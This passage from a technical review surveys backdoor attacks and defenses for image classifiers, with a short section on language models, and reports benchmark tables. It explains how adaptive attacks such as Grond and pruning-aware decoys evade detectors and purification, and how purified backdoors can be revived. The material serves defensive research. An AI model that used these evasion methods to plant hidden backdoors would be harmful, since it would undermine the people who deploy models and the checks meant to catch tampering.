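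The results on German traffic signs are less clear. SPECTRE removed none of the adaptive attacks' poison, but it also removed none of the poison from plain Blend, TaCT or input-aware triggers, so the disguise may not be why it failed against Adaptive-Blend. The patch attacks offer a better comparison, since SPECTRE removed all the BadNets poison and none of the Adaptive-Patch poison. Spectral Signatures caught 43.0% of the Adaptive-Blend images and 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch images, but it also deleted 18% and 25% of the clean data, respectively.

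The attacks also leave a trace in the representations. Qi and colleagues used the true labels, clean or poisoned, to train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The groups were much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but they still differed. This is not a working defense, because a real defender doesn't have those labels, but it shows that the filters missed a difference that a defender with more information might find.

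### Following an input through every layer

Some of the same researchers proposed confusion training, in which the defender trains a network on the suspect data together with randomly labeled clean images. The random labels disrupt what the network learns about ordinary features but leave the connection between trigger and target class intact. If the network still predicts a suspect image's given label, the image is probably poisoned. The method requires a small set of trusted images, but it doesn't require poisoned images to form a cluster.

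TED (2024), short for topological evolution dynamics, uses the whole network instead of its last layers. Its designers followed it with a version for adaptive attacks, which Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, describe along with the original. At each layer *l*, TED sorts a set of trusted images by their distance from the input and records K_l(x), the rank of the nearest one that belongs to the class the network predicted. An input to a network with N layers therefore gets a list of ranks:

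TED(x) = [K₁(x), K₂(x), …, K_N(x)]

Suppose a four-layer network classifies two images as airplanes. The first is a real airplane, with ranks 1, 1, 2 and 1, because other airplanes are close to it in every layer. The second is a truck with a trigger. It starts out among trucks and moves toward the airplanes as the trigger takes effect, so its ranks might be 40, 25, 6 and 1. Both images have rank 1 in the last layer, but the changes between layers add up to 2 for the airplane and 39 for the truck. TED learns what normal lists of ranks look like from clean images and flags the outliers.

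Mo and colleagues found that TED missed many inputs from adaptive attacks. TED learned a single standard of normality from all classes, which was broad enough to include some triggered images. TED-LaST instead learns a separate standard for each class, using 200 clean images per class. TED-LaST also gives more weight to the layers that separate the classes most clearly.

Both methods were tested on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that carried a trigger, and the F1 score combines precision with the share of triggered inputs the detector caught.

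| Data and attack | TED precision | TED F1 | TED-LaST precision | TED-LaST F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 87.6% | 69.4% | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch | 91.4% | 79.3% | 94.8% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs, Adaptive-Blend | 95.0% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| Traffic signs, Adaptive-Patch | 92.5% | 60.1% | 96.2% | 98.0% |

These scores imply that TED caught about 57% of the Adaptive-Blend inputs on CIFAR-10, while TED-LaST caught about 93%. On traffic signs, TED did nearly as well as TED-LaST against the same attack.

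The high precision depends on half the test inputs carrying a trigger. Mo and colleagues set the detector to wrongly flag about 5% of clean inputs. If only one input in a thousand carried a trigger, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector would catch about 93 of the 100 triggered ones and wrongly flag about 5,000 clean ones. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

TED-LaST also has an easier task than SPECTRE in one respect. It checks inputs while the model is in use, when the attacker uses the full trigger, whereas SPECTRE had to find training images with the weakened trigger. TED-LaST's results don't show that it could clean a poisoned training set.

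Mo and colleagues then combined correctly labeled triggered images and partial triggers with a trigger whose target depends on the source class and the trigger's strength. TED-LaST's F1 score against this attack on CIFAR-10 was 87.9%, compared with 76.4% for TED. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 86.4% for a model with a simple backdoor in the same experiments, so a careful buyer might have rejected it anyway. An attacker who knew about TED-LaST would also try to control how inputs move through the layers, but this attack only combines existing techniques.

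### Defenses that do not look for clusters

Adaptive-Blend targets one family of defenses, and several others can stop or weaken it. In the previous section's comparison, trigger inversion with BTI-DBF greatly reduced its ASR. Defenses that inspect the network's weights also stop it, as the next section explains. In Qi and colleagues' own tests, Neural Attention Distillation cut the ASR to 9.5% but also lowered clean accuracy from 91.6% to 81.2%.

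Adaptive-Patch is vulnerable to STRIP, the run-time check that lays other images over each input. STRIP flagged 99% of the triggered inputs, with a false positive rate of 10%. Qi and colleagues found that an attacker could reduce the share flagged to 35% by showing a fainter trigger, but the attack success rate then fell from 97.5% to 59.7%.

A defender can also use a model that the attacker has not touched. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model trained on images and their captions, which can classify pictures without training on the defender's data. The defense flags images whose labels CLIP gives a very low probability. To catch poisoned images with correct labels, it also flags images that the possibly backdoored network fits unusually easily. It then retrains the network on the images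 that look clean and trains it to unlearn the flagged ones. Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.2% to 0.2%.

A test of the CLIP-based defense against an informed attacker applied Adaptive-Blend's partial and fainter triggers to a clean-label attack with a wave pattern. The defense reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 2.4% or less. This is only indirect evidence about Adaptive-Blend itself, because Adaptive-Blend puts false labels on the images that create its backdoor. Those labels should help CLIP find the images, even if their representations resemble those of clean ones. The test also used a poison rate of 5%, far higher than Adaptive-Blend needs. The defense also depends on CLIP recognizing the classes. On photographs of house numbers, CLIP was right only 13.4% of the time, and one attack kept an ASR of 100%.

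Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, add a shallow branch beside the main network, train the two so that the branch absorbs the backdoor, and then discard the branch. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, the ASR of five attacks fell to 1.33% or less. The method relies on triggers being easier to learn than ordinary features. Adaptive-Blend would be a demanding test because its correctly labeled images are meant to stop the network from learning the trigger as a shortcut, but it is not among the ten attacks in their main comparison.

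Zhu and colleagues also question how general latent separation is. In their plots, BadNets images were fairly isolated when training started from a pretrained network, but mixed with clean images when it started from scratch. Qi and colleagues also trained from scratch, yet BadNets had the highest silhouette score of their eight attacks. A two-dimensional plot can hide a gap that exists in the full representation. SPECTRE removed every BadNets image in Qi and colleagues' experiments, which is firmer evidence that their networks had such a gap. The gap may still depend on the network design and the poison rate, which was 10% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

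## Backdoors spread through the weights to survive pruning

A defender who can't reconstruct the trigger or find the poisoned images can still try to remove the backdoor from the trained network, because the backdoor is stored in the weights whatever the trigger looks like. If only a few neurons carry it, deleting those neurons should remove it. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) introduced one of the first defenses based on this idea, along with an attack designed to defeat part of that defense.

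### Pruning and decoy neurons

Liu and colleagues rebuilt three backdoors from earlier work. A pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network identify anyone as one chosen person, a noise pattern made a speech network misclassify spoken digits, and a sticker made a traffic-sign network misclassify signs, with no particular wrong answer intended.

To prune a network, the defender runs clean inputs through it, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons starting with the least active. The first neurons deleted respond to nothing, so removing them has no effect. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so removing them sharply lowers the attack success rate (ASR). Further pruning lowers clean accuracy. The defender can't measure ASR without knowing the trigger, so they use the drop in clean accuracy to decide when to stop. When Liu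 and colleagues allowed a 4% drop, the ASR fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

The pruning-aware attacker controls training and prunes the network before the defender does. The attacker trains the network on clean data, removes the neurons that are quiet on that data, and trains the backdoor into the rest. The attacker then puts the quiet neurons back, because the customer specified the architecture, and makes sure they stay quiet. The defender prunes these decoys first, and by the time pruning reaches the backdoor, it is also removing neurons that the network needs for ordinary inputs.

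Pruning alone failed against this attack. In the face network, the ASR stayed high until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, lowering the ASR to 13% now reduced clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. The traffic-sign backdoor also survived pruning, although concealing it had lowered its ASR from 99% to 90% before any defense was applied.

### What fine-tuning added

Fine-tuning on clean data changes only the neurons that clean inputs activate, so it should leave dormant backdoor neurons unchanged. The pruning-aware attack loses this protection because its backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs also activate. Liu and colleagues therefore pruned the network first and then fine-tuned it.

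| Network and attack | ASR before defense | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. It did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would choose it. The remaining attack success rate on traffic signs is high partly because any wrong answer there counts as a successful attack.

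The dormant-neuron explanation doesn't fit every result. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary face backdoor, and it worked less well on the pruning-aware speech backdoor than on the ordinary speech backdoor.

The pruning-aware attack was designed to defeat pruning alone, not pruning combined with fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, so an attacker might find weights that contain the backdoor and barely change during training on clean data. Liu and colleagues had no proof that this was impossible.

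### Finding neurons by their sensitivity

Later defenders looked for unusually sensitive neurons. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) makes small, deliberately harmful changes to neurons' weights, then removes the neurons where these changes most strongly activate the backdoor. It needs some clean data and careful tuning.

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), which Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced, needs only the weights. A channel is the output of one filter in a convolutional layer, and papers on pruning often call it a neuron. A small trigger has to cause a large change in the network's answer, so some channels probably amplify small changes in the image. The Lipschitz constant of a function *g* measures the greatest possible amplification. It is the smallest number L for which

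‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. Computing it exactly for a channel is hard, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel *k* in layer *l*:

L ≤ σ(W_k⁽ˡ⁾) · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) · … · σ(W⁽¹⁾)

Here σ is the spectral norm, the most by which a set of weights can stretch an input vector. All channels in a layer share every factor except the first, so the defender needs to compare only that one. CLP deletes channel *k* if

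σ(W_k⁽ˡ⁾) > μ + u·s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of these norms within the layer, and u sets how extreme a channel must be.

Suppose the channel norms in a layer have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the defender sets u to 3, which puts the cutoff at 1.6. If the backdoor depends on one channel with a norm of 2.4, CLP deletes that channel. If the attacker can spread the same effect over ten channels with norms of 1.4, CLP keeps all ten because they are below the cutoff.

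To check that amplification points to backdoors, Zheng and colleagues measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger, which they call trigger-activated change. In a BadNets model, most of the channels with extreme changes also had abnormally high bounds. Defenders can't measure this change directly because they don't have the trigger.

On CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the average ASR of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. It took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. All seven attacks predated CLP, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the cutoff. The best value of u also varied with the network design, from 3 or 4 for most networks to about 9 for VGG-16.

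### Twelve attacks against defenses that change the weights

In the comparison of 12 attacks and 17 defenses mentioned earlier in the discussion of trigger inversion, Xu and Koffas tested how well existing attacks survive defenses of this kind. They ran all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 against nine purification methods, four based on pruning and five on fine-tuning. The other eight defenses are detectors, which they tested on only a few of the attacks.

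The table shows three of the nine methods. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network in a way that shrinks unusually large weights, which tend to belong to backdoor neurons. Of the four attacks not yet introduced, AdvDoor uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger, BppAttack slightly coarsens an image's colors, DFST uses extra training to keep the network from relying on simple trigger features, and DFBA edits a few weights directly. The last column shows how many of the nine methods left the ASR above 60%, the threshold Xu and Koffas used for counting an attack as having survived.

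| Attack | ASR before defense | After fine-pruning | After CLP | After FT-SAM | Methods survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 71.7% | 49.0% | 2.8% | 2 |
| Blend | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 4 |
| Label-consistent | 100% | 93.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 2 |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 96.5% | 97.8% | 24.0% | 5 |
| AdvDoor | 100% | 98.7% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 4 |
| Input-aware triggers | 97.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0 |
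| WaNet | 99.4% | 4.6% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0 |
| BppAttack | 99.9% | 18.9% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 99.7% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 22.4% | 4 |
| SSDT | 90.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0 |
| DFST | 100% | 93.8% | 3.5% | 0% | 1 |
| DFBA | 100% | 0% | 9.6% | 5.2% | 2 |

These results are strong evidence that an adaptive attack doesn't beat every defense. Input-aware triggers and WaNet defeated Neural Cleanse, but all nine purification methods stopped them. The methods also stopped SSDT, which was designed to hide triggered images among clean ones inside the network. A defender wouldn't have needed to match the method to the attack, because FT-SAM alone reduced every attack's success rate to 24% or less and lowered clean accuracy by less than three percentage points each time.

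Adaptive-Blend, which hides poisoned images from activation-based filters, was harder to remove. It survived fine-pruning, ANP, CLP and ordinary fine-tuning. A fine-tuning method called FST, which pushes the network's features away from those of the backdoored model, reduced its ASR to 1.2% and left clean accuracy at 90.9%. Another method reduced the ASR to 1.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%.

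Fine-pruning did poorly overall and had no effect on Blend, an attack that is a year older. CLP did worse on BadNets than in its designers' tests, where it had reduced the attack success rate to 1.4%. A defense's reported strength therefore depends on how the tester trained the backdoored network.

Xu and Koffas then used the triggers to find out why purification works. In ten of the attacks, a few neurons changed far more than the rest when the trigger appeared, and deleting those neurons removed the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. Hiding a backdoor in the pixels or the activations had not prevented these neurons from forming. Abad and colleagues found that only 9 of the 183 defense papers they reviewed measured how well the attacks were hidden, and they recommend testing every defense on attacks that hide in different places.

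The results are less clear on larger images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Xu and Koffas found that AdvDoor kept an ASR above 60% against all three purification methods they tried, including 98.9% against FT-SAM. However, they shortened the FT-SAM run because its default settings had lowered clean accuracy to 46.5% on this dataset. They considered the shorter run harmless because FT-SAM usually finishes within 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10, but results on CIFAR-10 are only indirect evidence about a larger dataset and a different network.

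### How Grond avoids prominent neurons

Xu and Koffas responded with Grond, a supply-chain attack in which the attacker runs a version of the defense during training. After each pass through the training data, the attacker applies a criterion like CLP's and resets the weights of any channel over the cutoff to the layer's average. The network keeps learning the backdoor, but the resets keep it from relying on a few strong channels for long, so over many passes the backdoor spreads across neurons that each contribute a little. This resembles adversarial training, in which a developer makes a model robust by attacking it as it learns.

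The trigger, a faint perturbation, makes this easier because it already pushes a separately trained clean network toward the target class. The victim network therefore has less to learn than it would with an arbitrary patch. The attacker adds the perturbation only to images from the target class and keeps their correct labels.

Both the resetting step and the trigger help Grond survive FT-SAM. In one network, the ASR after FT-SAM was 92.0% with the resetting step and 2.4% without it. Xu and Koffas also tested the resetting step with a small picture of a car as the trigger. That backdoor survived CLP, but FT-SAM reduced its ASR to between 7% and 31%. Random noise of the same strength as Grond's perturbation hardly worked as a trigger, with an ASR of 1.3% before any defense.

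Among older attacks, adding the resetting step also raised the ASR of BadNets, Blend and Adaptive-Blend after ANP, but it made little difference to WaNet and input-aware triggers, which probably depend on strong internal features.

### How well Grond survived

The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR. The traffic signs are German. The last column is the ImageNet subset, for which Xu and Koffas used a different network.

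| Defense | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% / 98.0% | 95.8% / 95.4% | 80.9% / 94.1% |
| *Pruning* | | | |
| Fine-pruning | 93.1% / 99.7% | – | – |
| ANP | 91.4% / 94.0% | – | – |
| CLP | 93.3% / 87.9% | 91.3% / 93.2% | 80.3% / 93.8% |
| RNP | 91.8% / 85.2% | – | – |
| *Fine-tuning* | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.8% / 94.3% | – | – |
| FT-SAM | 92.0% / 80.1% | 93.8% / 71.8% | 79.1% / 95.1% |
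| I-BAU | 90.4% / 93.9% | 93.1% / 94.3% | 76.9% / 87.8% |
| FST | 93.3% / 99.9% | – | – |
| BTI-DBF | 91.9% / 99.0% | – | – |

No method in the table removed the backdoor. FT-SAM came closest, but the trigger still worked on 72% of traffic signs. Lowering the poison rate on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 0.5% weakened the attack only a little, and the ASR was still 76.9% after FT-SAM.

Two detectors that check inputs at run time also failed against Grond. IBD-PSC caught every triggered BadNets image but none of Grond's. Scale-up caught at most 24% of Grond's triggered images and wrongly flagged 16% to 18% of clean images.

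Xu and Koffas also tested stronger defenders. When they pruned the network using the real trigger, which no actual defender would have, removing the most affected neurons also damaged clean accuracy. Retraining the network to resist adversarial perturbations left the ASR at 89.7% and lowered clean accuracy to 88.6%, even though this defense seemed well suited to this kind of trigger.

### Defenses that worked against Grond

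Several defenses stopped Grond under particular conditions. Confusion training, which uses randomly labeled images to expose poisoned ones, found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images at a poison rate of 5% and wrongly flagged 671 clean ones. At 2.5%, it found only 115 of 1,250 and wrongly flagged 7,220. An attacker can evade it by poisoning fewer images, because Grond's attack success rate was still 92.9% at a poison rate of 0.5%. The defense also requires access to the training data.

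The choice of network made a larger difference. Xu and Koffas repeated the attack on four other designs, and purification sometimes worked:

- On VGG-16, I-BAU reduced the ASR to 14.5% when the attacker had computed the trigger on a different kind of network. With a trigger computed on VGG-16 itself, 76.5% remained.
- On InceptionNeXt-Tiny, FT-SAM and FST reduced the ASR to 2.2% and 3.8% when the trigger came from another design. Both left it above 90% when the trigger came from the same one.
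- On DenseNet121, FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 23.9% with a borrowed trigger and to 16.9% with a matching one, so matching the designs didn't always help the attacker.

Grond was also easier to remove when the attacker used false labels at a poison rate of 5%, where FT-SAM reduced the ASR from 100% to 0%. At a rate of 0.5%, however, the ASR after FT-SAM was 99.0%, so false labels don't reliably make the backdoor easier to remove.

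Grond requires control of training. Xu and Koffas tried to make a version that only poisons the data. They added triggered images to the other classes, with their correct labels, to keep the network from responding too strongly to the trigger. The best version had an attack success rate of 90.8%, which CLP reduced to 5.8%. Someone who can only poison a public dataset therefore can't get Grond's resistance this way, but a company that trains models for others could get it by using Grond itself.

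### Later measurements

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks by the traces they leave in images, activations and weights. Two of Grond's designers co-wrote the paper. Grond left small traces in the weights, as intended, but it was less effective on some other datasets. Before any defense, its ASR was 58.7% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and 60.2% on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. At a poison rate of 0.3%, the attack failed on Imagenette, with an ASR of 1.8%.

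Newer measurements don't fully support Abad and colleagues' description of Grond as stealthy in images, activations and weights. On a VGG-16 network, its silhouette score, which measures the separation between clean and poisoned images, was 0.317, lower than BadNets' 0.515 but higher than Adaptive-Blend's 0.243. Tajalli and colleagues also rate the changes that clean-label attacks such as Grond make to images as relatively large.

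A defender could also look for networks whose channels have suspiciously even amplification bounds. The highest bound of any channel was 3.6 in a Grond model on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.1 in a clean one. It was also lower than in the clean model on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. But the difference disappeared on TinyImageNet, and an honest developer who limits amplification to make a model more robust might produce the same pattern.

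### Pruning language models

Researchers have begun to adapt pruning to language models, with mixed results. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) removed attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, from a backdoored model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was an unusual sentence structure. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model labeled 41.7% of negative test reviews as positive. The best pruning method reduced this to 31.7%, and fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning reduced it to 33.4%.

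*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on models that generate text. Its method searches for trigger-like words, finds the neurons most closely tied to them and prunes about 0.1% of the network's neurons. Across six models, this reduced the ASR by more than 95% relative to its starting value. The method relies on a small group of neurons carrying the backdoor, an assumption that Grond was designed to violate in image classifiers.

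## Backdoors that return after a defense has removed them

Researchers usually judge a purification method by the attack success rate (ASR) that remains afterward. A low ASR shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the network may still hold most of the connection between the trigger and the target class, weakened just enough for the trigger to fail. In 2024, two groups looked for such remnants by training purified models a little further and by altering the trigger.

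### Relearning a backdoor from a few images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, use the term post-purification robustness for a purified model's ability to resist revival of its backdoor. They measure it with the Retuning Attack, which trains the purified model for five more passes over 1,000 images, almost all of them clean. On CIFAR-10, the set contained one poisoned image for Blend, two for the label-consistent attack, five for BadNets and ten for ISSBA. If the attack success rate (ASR) jumps after so little training, the defense probably left most of the backdoor in the network.

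That inference requires a control, because enough poisoned images would plant a backdoor in any network. Min and colleagues report that ten BadNets images would significantly raise a clean model's attack success rate, so they used only five. They also tested exact purification, in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled images that contain it.

The table gives the ASR before and after retuning for CIFAR-10 models with a poison rate of 5%. I-BAU fine-tunes the model on adversarial perturbations that could act as triggers. The last row shows a defense that Min and colleagues designed in response to their findings.

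| Model | BadNets | Blend | ISSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
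| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1% → 100% | 0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |
| PAM | 1.1% → 3.9% | 1.7% → 2.7% | 1.2% → 3.3% | 4.9% → 8.3% |

The clean model learned almost nothing from the same poisoned images, which is strong evidence that the five standard methods had left part of the backdoor in place. Retuning changed the clean accuracy of the FST models by no more than 0.1 points, so an owner checking accuracy would have had no warning.

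The backdoor didn't always return. With a larger network, ResNet-50, retuning after I-BAU raised the BadNets ASR to only 17.9%. At a poison rate of 1%, the ASR of the Blend backdoor stayed at 0.8% after ANP.

### Moving the change into the input

Retuning requires control of the weights, which an attacker may not have once the defender takes over the model. Min and colleagues' Query-based Reactivation Attack tries to get the same effect by changing the input. The attacker trains a generator φ, a small network that produces a faint perturbation for each image:

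minimize over φ: S(l(W_r; x), l(W_p; x + ε·φ(x))) + α·ℓ(f(W_e; x + ε·φ(x)), y)

l(W; x) is the raw output of the model with weights W, and S measures how far apart two outputs are. The first term trains the generator to make the output of the purified model (W_p) on the perturbed image match that of the retuned model (W_r) on the original image. The constant ε keeps the perturbation small, and α scales the second term.

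The second term penalizes any perturbation that makes the exactly purified model (W_e) give a wrong label. Min and colleagues added it because the first term alone produced perturbations that also fooled clean models, as ordinary adversarial examples do.

On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the attack success rate on purified models by an average of 66 percentage points. It had little effect on clean models, but this is a weaker control than the one for retuning because the second term trains the generator to avoid affecting a model that behaves like a clean one.

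The attack requires the purified model's weights because its generator learns from a retuned copy of that model, although Min and colleagues describe it as needing only queries. Their transfer test is a better guide to what an attacker without the weights could achieve. They optimized perturbations against one purification method and used them on models purified by others, with an average ASR of 32.1%.

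### Why purified models relearn so quickly

To explain the difference between exact and ordinary purification, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model (W₀) with those of a purified one (W₁):

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

The mixture is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the purified model at t = 1. Between these points, the attack success rate (ASR) with ordinary purification rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, the ASR was still no more than 2% at that stage and stayed low until the backdoored model's share passed 80%.

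Mixing an exactly purified model with an ordinarily purified one produced no such rise. Min and colleagues conclude that both kinds of purification reach the same region of low ASR, but ordinary methods stop near its edge, so a little training on poisoned images can move the model back out.

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) tries to push the model further in. The defender first uses BTI-DBF to recover an approximate trigger, then fine-tunes on clean images and on correctly labeled images that carry this trigger. Each update has two steps:

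W̃ = W + ρ·(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

W ← W − η·∇L(W̃)

The defender first takes a step of length ρ from the current weights W back toward the backdoored model. At this point, W̃, the backdoor is stronger, so the gradient of the loss L is larger than at W. The defender then updates W with that gradient, using learning rate η. This keeps the weights changing after ordinary fine-tuning would have converged.

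Two comparisons support this explanation. Models purified with BTI-DBF's recovered triggers and FT-SAM, but without the backward step, returned to an ASR of at least 92% after retuning. When Min and colleagues increased ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 against the Blend attack, the ASR after retuning fell from 33.3% to 0.3%, while the purified model's clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%.

PAM did somewhat worse on TinyImageNet, where retuning brought the ISSBA backdoor back to 14.3%. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues also used a different ρ for different attacks, although a real defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. They suggest choosing ρ by how much clean accuracy the defender is willing to lose. The four attacks they tested all predate PAM, so none was designed to evade it.

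### Waking a backdoor with a modified trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for remnants in the activations. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model and compared their activations on triggered images across models. Their backdoor existence coefficient is

BEC = average over layers of (S_purified − S_clean)/(1 − S_clean)

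where S_purified and S_clean are the similarities of the purified and clean models to the backdoored one. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.3 in some layer. The layer's score is then 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1.

Many purified models had high scores and an attack success rate near zero. Models purified with FST had especially high scores, perhaps because FST resets the network's last layer, which could disconnect the backdoor from the output without removing it from earlier layers.

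Zhu, Liang and Wu then searched for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again on every image. They tried this with full access to the weights, with queries that return prediction scores, and with substitute models the attacker had purified. The results below are averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. SAU, like I-BAU, trains the model on adversarial perturbations.

| Defense | Original trigger | Modified trigger, weights known | Modified trigger, queries only |
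|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

The query attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image, which the operator of a deployed model might notice or block. Optimizing triggers on substitute models purified with three weaker defenses avoided these queries, and the triggers reached 80.6% against SAU and 70.3% against FST.

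However, the same search also works on models that never had a backdoor. For one network on CIFAR-10, when the attacker knew the weights, the modified trigger succeeded on 93.9% of images in purified models and 85.0% in clean ones. When the attacker could only query the model, the rates were 59.9% and 57.0%. Most of the success on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from ordinary adversarial perturbation, which threatens any undefended classifier. The TinyImageNet results are better evidence of a dormant backdoor because, with known weights, the trigger succeeded on 71.0% of images in purified models and only 39.8% in clean ones.

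Adding random noise to each query was a poor defense. In a test with FT-SAM, the strongest noise lowered clean accuracy to 70.1% but left the attack success rate at 74.6%.

### BI-BAU and its tests

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, propose a defense called BI-BAU. They argue that the best images for unlearning a backdoor are ones that the backdoored model misclassifies and a clean model would still classify correctly. The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the model it is repairing as an estimate of one. It alternates between two steps:

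1. It perturbs clean images so that they fool the backdoored model but remain recognizable to the current one. It also pushes their internal features toward those associated with the backdoor.
2. It trains the current model to give those images their correct labels, with a penalty for changing weights that matter on ordinary inputs.

One version needs to know the attacker's target class. The table shows the version that doesn't, and its results are averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, including Narcissus and the two adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues. RNP is another pruning method.

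| Defense | Clean accuracy | ASR after purification | ASR after retuning | ASR after query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| RNP | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% | 44.8% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
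| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |

Zhu, Wei and colleagues conclude that every practical method except PAM fails this test, and that PAM is unreliable against attacks whose features overlap with ordinary ones. After retuning, the attack success rate with PAM was 72.7% for Narcissus and 69.6% for SIG, a clean-label attack that uses a wave pattern.

They still count BadNets among the attacks PAM resists, although they measured 58.1% after retuning. Min and colleagues had measured 1.5% at the same poison rate of 10%, also with five poisoned images. Differences between the retuning sets may explain part of this gap. The later paper reports using 0.02% of the training data as clean images, or 10 images, while Min and colleagues used almost 1,000. If 0.02% is not a misprint, poisoned images made up far more of the later set, which would make a backdoor easier to learn.

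The result for Refool, which uses fake reflections as triggers, is also hard to interpret. After retuning, ASR rose to 82.5% for the model defended with PAM, but it also reached 70.8% for the model defended by fine-tuning with the real trigger. Retuning may therefore have planted a new backdoor rather than revived the old one.

On TinyImageNet, retuning after BI-BAU brought SIG back to 96.7% and Narcissus to 66.7%, and the defense lowered average clean accuracy from 47.8% to 36.3%. BI-BAU also used different settings for the harder attacks, which again assumes knowledge a defender would lack.

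They tested an attacker who knew about BI-BAU when planting the backdoor, by modifying Qi and colleagues' two attacks so that training pulled the features of poisoned images toward those of the target class. BI-BAU kept the attack success rate at or below 8.8% after retuning and 7.8% after the query-based attack. But clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points, to about 75%, so the attacker had still made the purified model much less useful. To revive the backdoor, they reused Min and colleagues' two attacks without adapting them to BI-BAU. They acknowledge that an attacker who makes the two sets of features overlap even more might get past the defense.

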